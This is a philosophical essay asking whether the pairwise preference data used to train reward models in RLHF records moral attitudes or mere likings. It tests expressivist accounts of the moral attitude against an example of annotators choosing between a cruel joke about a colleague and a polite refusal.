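# Moral attitudes and mere likings in pairwise preference data

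## Pairwise comparisons, reward models and the expressivist view of moral judgement

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on people's choices between answers. Expressivism is a view in metaethics, the study of what moral judgements are and what moral words mean. Expressivists hold that moral sentences get their meaning from the desire-like attitudes they express, not from facts they describe. On this view, calling lying wrong expresses disapproval of lying.

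Developers collect large datasets of people's preferences for RLHF. Because preferences are desire-like attitudes, these datasets resemble a direct record of morality as expressivists understand it. But people also prefer answers of a certain length, and many prefer a friendly tone to a curt one, and expressivists do not count those likings as moral judgements.

### From two answers to a trained model

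The procedure starts from a base model, which has only learned to predict what comes next, from a large body of text. Lambert (2026) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base model Lambert tried named George W. Bush, then went on to an executive order, a treaty on plant varieties and the weekday on which 2009 began. Developers therefore first train the model on questions paired with good answers, until it replies as an assistant would.

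Next, the developers collect human choices. An annotator, usually a paid worker, sees a prompt (the user's request) and two responses, and picks the better one. This is a pairwise comparison. The developers label the response she picked "chosen" and the other "rejected", and a preference dataset is a long list of such prompts and pairs. They ask for choices because for many requests nobody can write down a rule for a good answer. Lambert's *The Nature of Preferences* illustrates this with two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each written by a different chatbot. Unlike the question of who is president, the question of which poem is better has no answer that a program could look up.

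On these comparisons they train a reward model. It is usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer at the end, which turns a prompt and a response into a single number, the score. The link between scores and choices comes from a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each item has a positive strength *p*, and a judge picks A over B with probability *p*(A) / (*p*(A) + *p*(B)). If one writes each strength as the exponential of a score *r* and divides through by the strength of A, the formula becomes:

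P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If the reward model gives A a score of 2.0 and B a score of 0.9, the difference is 1.1. Since exp(−1.1) is about 0.33, and 1 divided by 1.33 is about 0.75, the model predicts that an annotator will pick A about 75% of the time. Only the difference counts, so scores of 102.0 and 100.9 would give the same prediction, and equal scores give 50%.

Developers train the reward model to minimise a penalty, which for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice. If the model gave A a probability of 0.75, the penalty is about 0.29 if the annotator picks A and about 1.39 if she picks B, so an unexpected choice changes the scores more than an expected one. If 75 out of 100 annotators pick A, the total penalty on that pair is smallest when A's score is about 1.1 higher than B's. The fitted difference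 therefore represents how often people pick one response over the other.

In the last step, the language model writes responses to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. The score only approximates what people want, and training too hard to raise it makes the responses worse, so developers add a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. Some developers skip the reward model, for example by using Direct Preference Optimization, a method from 2023 that trains the language model directly on the responses people chose and rejected.

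A single score has to represent everything that made one response better than the other. The usual mathematical justification is a 1947 theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, which shows that one numerical scale can represent a person's preferences if they obey a few axioms, including that her rankings are never circular. According to *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, the lecture notes to the RLHF Book, essentially none of these conditions holds in RLHF. Preferences drift while people label, depend on context and framing, can become circular when the options are complex, and have many dimensions. Developers use the score because it often works well. Lambert also points out that "value" has two meanings. In reinforcement learning it is an estimate of future reward, while in discussions of AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems act in line with human aims) it is a moral principle.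 Readers may therefore think a paper about learning values in the first sense is about learning moral principles.

Accounts of this training also differ on whether its purpose is to teach moral values or mere likings. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), which compares alignment with legal theory, treats RLHF as still the basis for getting human values into AI, though other techniques now supplement it. Lambert, who has trained several openly released models this way, calls the preference stage "largely about *style*" and about subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. He does not consider it trivial, and he mentions that one of its early uses was to make models harmless as well as helpful. Both descriptions can be true of one dataset, because a single click can teach a model both to use fewer bullet points and to refuse a request.

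### Beliefs, desires and two lists

Expressivists rely on a distinction that Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated in *Intention* (1957) with two lists. A man shops from a list, and a detective follows him and writes down whatever he puts in his basket. Both lists are meant to match the basket, but they can fail in different ways. Suppose the shopping list has butter on it and the man buys margarine. The mistake is in his shopping, and changing "butter" to "margarine" on his list would not correct it. If the detective wrote "butter", the mistake is in his list, and he corrects it by changing the list, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

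Philosophers call this difference direction of fit. A belief is like the detective's list because it is supposed to fit the world, so a rational person who believes that the shop is open gives up the belief when she finds the door locked. A desire is like the shopping list because the world is supposed to fit it, so she can go on wanting the shop to be open even after she finds the door locked.

Non-cognitivism is the claim that moral judgements are attitudes like desires, emotions and plans, which the world can satisfy or fail to satisfy, rather than beliefs. Someone who judges that torture is wrong has an attitude of this kind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethical Expressivism* defines expressivism as this psychological claim combined with a claim about language, that moral sentences get their meaning from the attitudes they express. Earlier non-cognitivists such as A. J.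 Ayer and C. L. Stevenson had mostly made the negative claim that moral sentences do not state propositions that could be true or false. Many philosophers still use "non-cognitivism" and "expressivism" interchangeably.

Expressing an attitude is different from reporting it. A person who says she dislikes something makes a statement about herself, which may be false, but she can also express her dislike without reporting it, by booing or hissing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* uses these cases to distinguish non-cognitivists from subjectivists, who think that "lying is wrong" is a true or false report of the speaker's disapproval. Ayer thought the sentence was closer to a boo. He rendered it as "Lying!!", with the shape and thickness of the exclamation marks showing that the feeling was "a special sort of moral disapproval".

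### Why philosophers hold the view

Moral judgements seem to motivate people. If someone says she ought to visit her sick father but feels no inclination to go, a listener may doubt that she means it. Non-cognitivists argue from this that a moral judgement necessarily brings some motivation with it. They also accept a theory, going back to Hume, that a belief never motivates anyone without a desire. They conclude that a moral judgement cannot be only a belief.

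Some critics deny Hume's theory. Others deny that moral judgements always motivate, and point to the amoralist, a person who sincerely agrees that stealing is wrong and does not care. The philosopher R. M. Hare answered that such a person uses "wrong" in inverted commas, to mean what other people call wrong, but many opponents doubt that this explains every amoralist. The non-cognitivist can adopt a weaker premise, that moral judgements normally motivate, or motivate rational people. But this gives non-cognitivism less support, since a belief that normally comes with a desire would fit the weaker premise too.

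A further argument starts from people who apply moral words to different things. Hare imagined missionaries among cannibals who commend different people from those the missionaries commend. He argued that we would still translate the cannibals' word of commendation as "good", because they use it as we use ours, to guide choices. If the word only described the people it was applied to, the two groups would be talking about different qualities and could not disagree. Stevenson made the same objection to subjectivism: two people who each report their own feelings about torture can both be right, so the theory cannot explain their disagreement. But an attitude for torture does conflict with an attitude against it, and he called this disagreement in attitude. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry, however, the appeal to disagreement may only highlight the practical, action-guiding character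 of moral judgement, which the argument from motivation already used.

The most famous objection to expressivism is the Frege-Geach problem. Someone can say "If lying is wrong, then getting your little brother to lie is wrong" without disapproving of lying, so the meaning of "lying is wrong" inside that sentence cannot simply be the speaker's disapproval. Much of the later work on expressivism tries to solve this problem. It bears more on expressivism's theory of meaning than on its psychology, and a choice between two responses is not a conditional sentence. The psychological claim, that a moral judgement is a desire-like attitude, is the part that matters for preference data.

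### The cruel joke

If that claim is right, the natural evidence for someone's morality is what she favours and rejects, and RLHF datasets record favouring and rejecting on a large scale. The records also seem to have the right form, because an annotator who picks a response acts on her attitude instead of reporting it as she would in a survey, which makes her closer to the person who boos.

The inference has a gap, though, because expressivists claim that every moral judgement is a desire-like attitude, and it does not follow that every desire-like attitude is a moral judgement. A football supporter who boos the visiting team sincerely expresses an attitude against it without judging the visitors to be wicked. The comparison with cheering and booing shows what moral judgements and mere likings share, but not how they differ. With the phrase "a special sort", Ayer indicates that there is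 a difference but does not explain it. The explanation matters more now that philosophers have offered expressivist theories of other kinds of talk, including claims about what is funny. Expressivists have proposed several features to distinguish the moral attitude, such as a demand that other people share it.

*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) draws a similar distinction between moral preferences, which concern harms to others and aim at impartiality, and self-interested ones, which favour whatever is best for the person choosing. But the preferences it studies are rankings of possible actions in moral dilemmas, so the researchers know from the set-up that the question is moral. Someone comparing two chatbot answers may face no dilemma, or may face one and treat it as a question of style.

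Suppose a user asks a chatbot for help writing a cruel joke about a colleague. Response A is the joke, which is funny, and Response B politely declines. Many different mental states could lead an annotator to choose either response, including likings, which are favourable reactions that make no claim on other people.

| What moves the annotator | Response picked | Kind of state |
|---|---|---|
| She laughs at the joke | A | Liking |
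| She finds refusals tedious to read | A | Liking |
| She disapproves of chatbots that lecture adults | A | Moral attitude |
| Her instructions rank helpfulness first | A | Compliance with a rule |
| She disapproves of humiliating a colleague | B | Moral attitude |
| She enjoys the courteous tone of the refusal | B | Liking |
| She has heard the joke before and it bores her | B | Liking |
| Her instructions tell her to reject demeaning content | B | Compliance with a rule |
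| She thinks the joke would embarrass the company that pays her | B | Prudence |
| She has no settled view and wants to finish the batch | A or B | No attitude to either response |

An annotator may pick the joke on moral principle, or pick the refusal merely because they like good manners. The rows about instructions are also plausible, since *Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes annotators as working "according to a policy that tells them what to prefer".

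Suppose 75 of 100 annotators pick the refusal. A reward model fitted to this pair alone will score B about 1.1 above A, whether all 75 disapproved of humiliating the colleague or all 75 had heard the joke before. A fresher joke that was just as cruel might win over most of the annotators who had heard the first one, but it would give those who disapproved of the cruelty no reason to change their choice. A developer who wants to know how the trained model will treat the next cruel request therefore has a practical reason to find out which group supplied the data.

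An annotator may also be in several of these states at once. She may laugh at the joke, disapprove of it, feel embarrassed at having laughed, and pick B. All of these are attitudes in the expressivist's sense, and the expressivist has to explain which one is the annotator's moral judgement.

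## How expressivists tell moral approval from liking

Calling the joke cruel does not settle which of the annotator's attitudes towards it is her moral judgement, since some people like jokes because they are cruel. In *Expressivism*, Simmons counts "cruel" as a thick term, one that both describes a thing and expresses an attitude towards it, but he points out that a speaker can cancel the attitude by adding that she does not mind the cruelty.

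### A special feeling, and a demand on other people

In *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), Ayer located the difference between moral approval and liking in the feeling expressed. On his account, someone who says "You acted wrongly in stealing that money" states only that the other person stole it, and "wrongly" expresses disapproval as a tone of horror would. He treated aesthetic judgements in much the same way, so a critic who calls a painting hideous is also expressing a feeling. Moral and aesthetic judgements can then differ only in the feelings they express and the responses they are meant to produce, and Ayer named the moral feeling without describing it.

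In *The Emotive Meaning of Ethical Terms* (1937), Stevenson began with the non-moral use of "good" because it is simpler. He read "This is good" as roughly "We like this", said in a way that encourages the hearer to like it too. The moral use concerns a stronger kind of approval. Someone who likes a thing is pleased when it prospers and disappointed when it does not, whereas someone who morally approves of it has "a rich feeling of security" when it prospers and is indignant or shocked when it does not. So an annotator who merely enjoys a chatbot's good manners will be disappointed if the next version is curt, while one who morally approves of its refusal to write humiliating jokes will be shocked if the next version writes them for anyone who asks.

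Stevenson called these descriptions rough and inaccurate. Alston, in *Moral Attitudes and Moral Judgments* (1968), gives one reason to agree, which is that a person can make a moral judgement coldly, with no indignation. An annotator on her two-hundredth pair of the day may reject the joke as wrong and feel only tired. The natural reply is to describe moral attitudes by tendencies, which the tired annotator can still have, instead of by present feelings. Alston himself thinks that anyone who morally disapproves of an act has some tendency to prevent such acts and to feel shock or dismay when they occur, and that anyone who feels obliged to do something tends to feel guilty for failing to do it.

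But people also feel indignation, dismay and shame outside morality. A football supporter may be indignant at a missed penalty, and a pianist may be dismayed by other people's wrong notes and ashamed of her own. One could answer that the supporter is only annoyed, and that real indignation includes the thought that someone acted wrongly. But then we must know what a moral judgement is before we can recognise the feeling, so the feeling can no longer explain the judgement. *Ethics and Language* (1944), Stevenson's main book, is open to the same objection, since on Alston's reading it distinguishes moral judgements from other evaluative ones by the moral attitudes they involve. Alston turns this difficulty into a dilemma for every definition of the moral attitude.

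Ayer and Stevenson also noticed that moral speakers try to change people. For Ayer, "It is your duty to tell the truth" contains a command to tell the truth, while "It is good to tell the truth" contains little more than a suggestion. Stevenson made this influence central to his theory. He argued that when you tell a man he oughtn't to steal, you are trying to make him disapprove of stealing. If you fail, you will feel that you have not convinced him, even if he fully admits that you and almost everyone else disapprove. Older theories treated moral language as a description of people's interests. Stevenson said that they differed from his own theory as describing a desert differs from irrigating it.

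The annotator who disapproves of humiliating a colleague would like others to reject it too, while the annotator who has heard the joke before does not care whether anyone else laughs at it. A demand that others share one's attitude therefore looks like a promising mark of moral approval, but Stevenson's own examples of people pressing their attitudes on each other are mostly not moral. In the 1937 article, one person wants to go to the cinema and the other to the symphony, and they argue by pointing out that Garbo is on at the Bijou and that Toscanini is conducting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* quotes other examples from *Ethics and Language*, including a museum curator who wants contemporary pictures while some of his advisers prefer old masters.

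A defender of Stevenson can reply that the couple make demands on each other only because they have to decide something together. If they decide to spend the evening apart, neither still objects to the other's taste. The annotator has no shared plans with a stranger who wants a cruel joke, but she still wants him to stop. This reply deals with the cinema case but not with every other case. A lover of old buildings may want strangers in distant cities to love the old buildings there, and Simmons remarks that even a favourable attitude to chocolate normally extends to other people eating it.

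A person may also hold a moral attitude without demanding that others share it. Stevenson allowed that people with opposed attitudes may let the matter rest because they are timid or aloof, or want to save time. An annotator who never argues with colleagues about a joke may think it just as wrong as an annotator who does.

### Judging alike when the roles change

Ayer conceded that a man who holds certain moral principles must, to be consistent, react morally to certain things in a certain way. R. M. Hare based his theory on this sort of consistency. He held that moral judgements are prescriptions, which guide action as orders do. But a sergeant can give an order for no reason, whereas moral judgements "have to be made for reasons", as Hare put it in a late phrase that Eggers (2016) quotes in *Nothing new in Ecumenia*. Someone who says that she ought to do something must say it because of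 some feature of the act, and that feature is equally a reason wherever else it occurs. From this Hare gets universalizability, the requirement that whoever judges one case must judge alike every case with the same relevant features, no matter who is in which role.

Ordinary reactions to inconsistency support Hare. Suppose someone says that it is wrong for you to break a promise to him but would not be wrong for him to break the same promise to you in exactly the same situation with the roles reversed. The profile *Richard M Hare* uses this case to show that the speaker's reasoning has gone wrong, whatever one thinks about promises. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if it is wrong for Stan to lie to his teacher but not to his mother, the two lies must differ in some further way, such as his reasons for telling them. Likings need no such difference. An annotator may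 laugh at a joke on Monday and find it flat on Friday without contradicting herself.

In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), Hare turned the requirement into a method of argument. In his example, A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law allows creditors to put debtors in prison. B is deciding whether to put A in prison.

1. B wants to put A in prison. This is only a want, and it commits him to nothing about anyone else.
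2. B says, "I ought to put A in prison, because he will not pay me." He has now given a reason.
3. The reason applies to anyone in his position, so B must accept that creditors in general ought to put such debtors in prison.
4. B is himself a debtor who does not pay. By his own principle, C ought to put him in prison.
5. To accept an "ought" sincerely is, for Hare, to prescribe that people act on it. B does not prescribe that C put him in prison, since he wants nothing of the kind.
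6. B must therefore give up the claim that he ought to imprison A, or else accept prison for himself.

B can go on wanting A in prison, but he cannot present that want as a moral judgement. Hare includes C to make the example vivid. The argument does not depend on C, because we can ask B to imagine himself in A's place.

The same method applies to the cruel joke. Suppose an annotator picks the joke and says that chatbots ought to write whatever an adult asks for. She must then imagine that she is the colleague, with the colleague's sensitivities instead of her own, that the user dislikes her, and that the joke spreads around her office. If she still holds that the chatbot ought to write it, her attitude is universal. If she no longer holds this, she may admit that she merely enjoyed the joke, or she may amend her principle to exclude requests for help in humiliating someone. She cannot avoid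 the test by adding an exception for people with her own job title and date of birth, because in the imagined case she has the colleague's.

Critics have wondered whether this last step makes sense. If the annotator imagines a person with the colleague's memories, fears and sense of humour, it is unclear in what sense she is imagining herself, or why this should affect what she now wishes. In *Moral Thinking* (1981) Hare answered that we cannot fully grasp what another person's suffering is like for him without coming to wish that it not happen to us if we were in his place. This is a large psychological claim, since a sadist seems able to grasp the suffering very well.

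The best-known difficulty for Hare's test is a person who passes it while trampling on others' interests in pursuit of an ideal. Hare (1963) examines such people in *Toleration and Fanaticism*, a chapter of *Freedom and Reason*. His main case is a Nazi who holds that Jews ought to die and who, when asked to suppose that he is a Jew, replies that in that case he ought to die too. Hare believed that very few people would say this and mean it. He expected that most Nazis would change their minds if shown seemingly cast-iron proof that their own parents were Jews. But he granted that logic cannot move the true fanatic.

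The fanatic is a serious objection to Hare's hope of reasoning people into decent conduct, but a much weaker objection to universalizability as a mark of moral attitudes. A horrible moral conviction is still a moral conviction, and we would be wrong to describe the fanatic as merely disliking Jews. Harmless tastes are harder cases for Hare. An annotator who prefers short answers may be happy to say that everyone, herself included, ought to get short answers. She easily passes the role-reversal test, yet her attitude is still a taste. Role reversal exposes attitudes that favour the person who holds them, but many tastes about style favour nobody.

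Hare recognized that aesthetic judgements are universalizable too, and he added the condition that moral principles override others. In his example, a man thinks that magenta should never go next to scarlet, but his wife gives him a magenta cushion for his scarlet sofa. He puts the cushion on the sofa because he also thinks he ought not to hurt her feelings, so the aesthetic principle gives way. By this measure, the lover of short answers holds a moral attitude only if she would put brevity before everything else she values. But people sometimes say that a small wrong was worth it, such as breaking a minor promise to hear a great singer, and they still regard the promise as a moral matter. Hare has to say that such a person either had not fully accepted the principle of keeping promises or had written an exception into it.

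Two further cases suggest that some moral attitudes are not universal. Eggers reports that Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues gave American undergraduates stories of deviant sexual behaviour and pressed them to defend their instant condemnations. Many said they just knew it was wrong but could not give a reason. Hare can accommodate them, because he allowed that people may judge by standards they are not fully aware of. Peter Winch's *The Universalizability of Moral Judgements* (1965) discusses Captain Vere in Melville's *Billy Budd*, who has a sailor hanged despite believing him innocent before God. Winch concluded that he could not have done it himself, but that it did not follow that Vere had acted wrongly. A defender of Hare may reply that Winch has reported only what he could bear to do, or that the judge's character is a relevant feature of the case. But if character counts, almost no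 two cases are alike, and universalizability rules out very little.

### Attitudes about attitudes

In *Ruling Passions* (1998), Simon Blackburn built on Stevenson's demand by asking how people feel about each other's reactions. He pictured a staircase. At the bottom are likes and dislikes, and a little higher is settled hostility to some kind of conduct, such as contempt for it or a habit of avoiding it. Above that are reactions to other people's reactions. If you are angry at what someone did, I may tell you that it is none of your business, and so deny that it is a moral issue. If I instead share your anger and urge others to share it, I am treating the matter as one of public concern. Further up, I am hostile to people who do not feel the anger, and near the top I am also hostile to people who feel it but tolerate those who do not.

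An annotator's attitude can be at any of these steps. She may prefer the refusal, despise the request, be glad that another annotator despised it, think less of one who laughed, or fall out with a supervisor who told her to let the others laugh if they liked. Blackburn built the staircase entirely from favouring and disfavouring, and he did not claim that morality begins at one exact step. The proposal appeals to expressivists chiefly because the annotator can reach the top step without acquiring any belief about moral facts.

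People can climb Blackburn's staircase, from disliking an act to hostility towards those who do it and those who tolerate it, for reasons that aren't moral. Some sticklers for grammar despise the misplaced apostrophe, the people who misplace it and the editors who let it pass. A vegetarian, by contrast, may think it wrong to eat meat but eat with friends who do, and feel no hostility to them or to anyone who tolerates them. Blackburn's account seems to count the stickler's attitude as moral and the vegetarian's as a preference. He can reply that people do moralise grammar, and that we are reluctant to call the result a moral view because we think it silly. He can also say that the vegetarian values tolerance, which holds back the hostility her view of meat-eating would otherwise produce. This second reply seems right for many vegetarians, but it makes the staircase hard to use as a test,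 since someone who stays at the bottom may have no strong feelings or may have two that conflict.

A higher-order attitude may also concern one's own desires instead of other people's. In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), David Lewis distinguished valuing something from wanting it. He described a thoughtful drug addict who badly wants his high, hates himself for wanting it, and wishes to be rid of the desire. The addict does not value the high. Lewis concluded that to value something is to desire to desire it. He was not an expressivist, because he thought claims about what is valuable are true or false, depending on what we would be disposed to value after imagining it as fully as we can. An expressivist can accept his account of valuing without this further claim.

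Harry Frankfurt had used a similar case in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). He thought the important state was a second-order volition, a person's wish that a particular desire be the one that moves them to act. His unwilling addict wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and wants the desire to refrain to win. Frankfurt also described a "wanton", an addict who may have the same conflict but does not care which desire wins. He also imagined a doctor who treats addicts and would like to feel their craving in order to understand them, but has no wish to take the drug. The doctor desires to desire the drug but plainly does not value it. This case is awkward for Lewis, who would have to require that the doctor want the desire for the sake of its object and not for what he could learn from having it.

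In *Free Agency* (1975), Gary Watson objected that a second-order wish is just another desire, and that being about a desire does not give it more authority or make it any more the person's own view. If it needs support from a third-order wish, that wish will need support too, and the series has no natural end. Frankfurt first answered that a person can identify with a desire decisively, and that the question of higher orders then does not arise for her. Watson thought this arbitrary. Frankfurt later compared such a person to someone checking a sum, who could always check it again but can stop without being arbitrary once she is confident that further checks would give the same result.

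The comparison with checking a sum explains why a person may stop reflecting. But checking a sum brings her closer to the right answer, and nothing in Frankfurt's account makes a second-order wish more likely to be good. Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery but wishes he had the strength to turn him in, because the adults around him have taught him that helping Jim is theft. Most readers side with his sympathy against his wish, but the wish shows what he thinks he ought to do. A second-order wish can therefore help to identify a person's moral judgement even when her first-order desire is the better guide to how to act.

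Second-order desires alone cannot distinguish moral approval from liking, because people have them about things that have nothing to do with morality. A man may wish that he liked opera because his friends go, or because he suspects that he is missing something. He desires to desire it, so Lewis must say that he values it, which is plausible. But he need not think that people who stay at home do wrong. Frankfurt said explicitly that the evaluations he had in mind need not be moral. Similarly, an annotator may wish she had not laughed at a joke because it humiliates someone, or because she would like a subtler sense of humour. Her wish shows that she does not stand by her amusement, but one has to ask why she has that wish to find out whether she objects on moral grounds.

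### Norms for guilt and resentment

Allan Gibbard returned to the moral feelings in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), but he did not require the judge to have them. On his account, to judge an act wrong is to accept norms about what it makes sense to feel. Björnsson and McPherson quote his definition in *Moral Attitudes for Non-Cognitivists*. An act is wrong if it violates standards for ruling out actions. Those standards count as moral because an agent would be to blame if he broke them in a normal frame of mind because he lacked sufficient motivation to keep them. He would be to blame if it would be rational for him to feel guilty and for others to resent him.

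The clause about a normal frame of mind separates wrongness from blame. If a widow overwhelmed by grief insults a friend who came to comfort her, she has done something wrong, but it may make no sense to resent her. Under Gibbard's definition, the insult is still wrong as long as resentment would make sense if she had said the same thing on an ordinary day because she did not care enough to hold back.

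For Gibbard, someone who calls a feeling rational is expressing her acceptance of norms that permit it, not describing the feeling, so the account remains expressivist throughout. In later work he put the point in terms of plans. To think that John acted wrongly is roughly to plan to resent him for it, and to plan to feel guilty if one were John. These are plans for how to feel from a special standpoint, which for resentment is one of full but impartial engagement. That excludes a grudge that the judge holds only because John is her rival.

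This account handles several of the cases that troubled the emotivists. The tired annotator can accept that the joke warrants resentment while feeling nothing. A man whose parents taught him that dancing is sinful may feel guilty whenever he dances but think that the guilt makes no sense. Gibbard can say that this man feels guilty without judging that he did wrong. Björnsson and McPherson add that the account separates what is morally wrong from what one ought not to do, all things considered, and that it can explain someone who rejects morality entirely as a person who rejects guilt and resentment. It also fits how we understand some requests. If someone asks you not to do something but insists that he would not hold it against you, he does not seem to think that it would be morally wrong.

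In the joke example, Gibbard's question is whether the annotator thinks that the colleague could fairly resent the user for having the joke written, and that the user ought to feel guilty about it. Her embarrassment at having laughed doesn't settle this, because people are embarrassed by slips, which need not warrant guilt. An annotator who just enjoys the refusal's courteous tone has nothing to resent in the joke. If an annotator disapproves of chatbots that lecture adults, the question is whether she thinks the company's conduct warrants resentment or just finds its product tiresome.

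Björnsson and McPherson raise a problem about reasons of the wrong kind. Suppose an annotator is convinced that offices would be kinder places if everyone resented jokes about colleagues, including harmless ones. She therefore plans to resent all such jokes, and to feel guilty if she makes one, but she does not thereby judge that the harmless ones are wrong. An expressivist could respond by counting only reasons that show resentment to be fitting, and excluding those that show it to be useful. But the easiest way to explain why resentment is fitting is to say that the act was wrong, which makes the expressivist's account of wrongness circular.

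A related worry is that if resentment is anger at being wronged, nobody can understand resentment without already understanding wrongness. Gibbard tried to identify guilt and anger without appealing to wrongness, by their typical causes and the actions they lead to. Anger moves people to retaliate, while guilt moves them to make amends, which tends to placate the person who is angry with them. It is doubtful that his account is enough to distinguish resentment from plain anger, since people are often angry with someone who blocks their way without wronging them.

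Other objections are that the account excludes people who seem to make moral judgements. The philosopher Shaun Nichols argued that children make them before they have the concepts of guilt and resentment. Gibbard suggested in reply that such children have "near-moral" concepts. This lets him keep his account, but it implies that a child who tells her brother that hitting is wrong has not quite made a moral judgement. Björnsson and McPherson also cite several sophisticated thinkers, including Derek Parfit and T. M. Scanlon, who deny that guilt and resentment are the right responses to wrongdoing but still seem to make moral judgements. Even Simmons, giving an ordinary example of a negative attitude to cheating, mentions contempt, disappointment and shame, but not guilt or resentment.

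### Where the marks disagree

For the annotator who laughs, disapproves and picks the refusal, all these proposals tend to single out the disapproval if it is strong and settled. They give conflicting results for less typical people, such as an annotator who rejects a response because of a misplaced apostrophe. Such errors dismay her, and she wants other annotators to reject them. She would apply the rule to her own writing, looks down on people who do not care about it, and is glad to care about it herself. So she has Stevenson's tendencies, makes his demand, passes Hare's role reversal, stands high on Blackburn's staircase and values correct punctuation in Lewis's sense. But she would probably deny that her rule overrides everything else, which is Hare's other test, and that the writer should feel guilty, which is Gibbard's.

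An annotator might think it wrong to help humiliate a colleague, and accept the same verdict if the roles were reversed, but not press her view on others or think less of those who find it funny. Hare counts her attitude as moral if it overrides her other principles, but she is near the bottom of Blackburn's staircase. Under Gibbard's definition, she has judged the act wrong only if she also thinks the colleague could fairly resent it.

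The table lists the marks in the order they came up. Most of the behaviour in its last column takes more than one click to observe.

| Mark | What it requires of the judge | Behaviour that would reveal it in the cruel-joke case |
|---|---|---|
| Special feeling | A tendency to feel secure when the thing prospers, and shocked or indignant when it does not | She is shocked, and not just disappointed, when a later version of the chatbot writes the joke |
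| Demand on others | A wish to change the attitudes of people who disagree | She tries to persuade an annotator who picked the joke, even though they have nothing to settle together |
| Universalizability | The same verdict on every case with the same relevant features, whoever occupies which role | She gives the same verdict when she is the target of the joke and has the target's sensitivities |
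| Overridingness | Letting the principle prevail over her other principles when they conflict | She rejects the joke even where it is much the funnier and better-written response |
| Ascent | Hostility to people who do not share her attitude, and at the top to people who tolerate them | She thinks less of those who laughed, and objects when a supervisor shrugs it off |
| Higher-order desire | A wish to have the desire, or a wish that it should be the one that moves her | She laughs, wishes that she had not, and tries to stop enjoying such jokes |
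| Norms for guilt and resentment | Acceptance that guilt makes sense for the agent, and resentment for others | She says that the colleague could fairly resent the user, whether or not she feels anything herself |

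## Whether any account of the moral attitude succeeds

Expressivists have to say which desire-like attitude is the moral one without including too much or too little. Their account must exclude the apostrophe stickler's attitude and include that of the annotator who condemns the joke but thinks no less of people who laugh at it. Alexander Miller, in a textbook on metaethics, called this the moral attitude problem, and Björnsson and McPherson call it the specification problem.

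Expressivists explain moral disagreement as a clash of attitudes, but many clashes of attitude are not moral. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jones disapproves of lying and of Quentin Tarantino's films, and Smith disapproves of neither. Only their disagreement about lying is moral. An expressivist who cannot say how Jones's two attitudes differ has not explained what a moral disagreement is.

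Some expressivists reply that the distinction matters little, because the important question is what to do, all things considered. Björnsson and McPherson think this changes the subject. A philosopher can hold both that judgements about what to do are desire-like and that moral judgements are beliefs about moral facts, and some defenders of moral facts have suggested this combination.

### Societies that blame differently

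Merli (2008), in *Expressivism and the Limits of Moral Disagreement*, argues that expressivist accounts of the moral attitude fail. If expressivists leave the attitude vague, they cannot tell moral judgements from other kinds of assessment. If they make it precise, a critic can describe people who lack it but still seem to have a moral dispute with us.

Older critics of expressivism relied on odd individuals, such as the amoralist or a depressed person who no longer cares about right and wrong. Expressivists reply that depression may hide a tendency the person still has, and that an amoralist may use "wrong" intending to talk about whatever his neighbours are talking about. These replies depend on a surrounding community that does care. Merli's argument also works for whole communities, where there are no such neighbours.

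The method comes from expressivists. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons devised moral twin earth cases, which are subtler versions of Hare's story about the missionaries and the cannibals. They imagined a population whose word "wrong" guides conduct and criticism as ours does, but whose judgements respond to somewhat different features of acts. Most people think we could disagree with this population about what is wrong. Horgan and Timmons inferred that the facts a moral word picks out do not settle its meaning. Merli's critic uses the same method but varies the attitude instead of the facts.

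Björnsson and McPherson challenge Gibbard's account, which ties wrongness to guilt and resentment. They imagine a society whose members use "wrong" to criticise much the same acts as we do, and who have much the same controversies about it. But these people typically feel contempt for wrongdoers and expect them to feel ashamed. Suppose an annotator from this society rejects a cruel joke about a colleague because she finds the user contemptible for requesting it. She seems to agree with an annotator from our society who thinks the colleague could fairly resent the user. On Gibbard's definition, however, she has made no moral judgement, so the two annotators do not share one.

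One could object that a society built on contempt and shame would differ from ours in many other ways, which might change our verdict. Björnsson and McPherson reply that guilt and resentment can still have some role there, as shame and contempt do among us. Only the standard link between the judgement and the emotion has to differ. If such a society is possible, the link to guilt and resentment cannot be part of what "wrong" means.

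An expressivist might say that to judge an act wrong is to plan some sanction for it, whether resentment, contempt or a calculated punishment. In reply, Björnsson and McPherson imagine a society that tries to prevent wrong acts but attaches no special importance to punishing them. Its members refrain from such acts themselves. When someone else is about to do one, they may threaten him, but they usually think there are better ways to stop him, such as making him aware of what he is doing or asking him to consider how it will affect other people's willingness to cooperate with him. An annotator from this society might want the chatbot to explain to the user how his colleague would feel, without wanting the user to suffer for having asked.

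Björnsson and McPherson argue that refusing to cooperate with someone is a sanction only if people do it to punish him or teach him a lesson. A person who stops lending money to a friend who never repays it may just want to keep her money. This answers the possible objection that a warning about lost cooperation amounts to a sanction. Björnsson and McPherson conclude that the members of this society share our concept of wrongness but have different ideas about how to treat wrongdoers. Their conclusion seems right, though it is less obvious than the verdict about contempt, because a society that never held anything against anyone would be harder to recognise as having morality.

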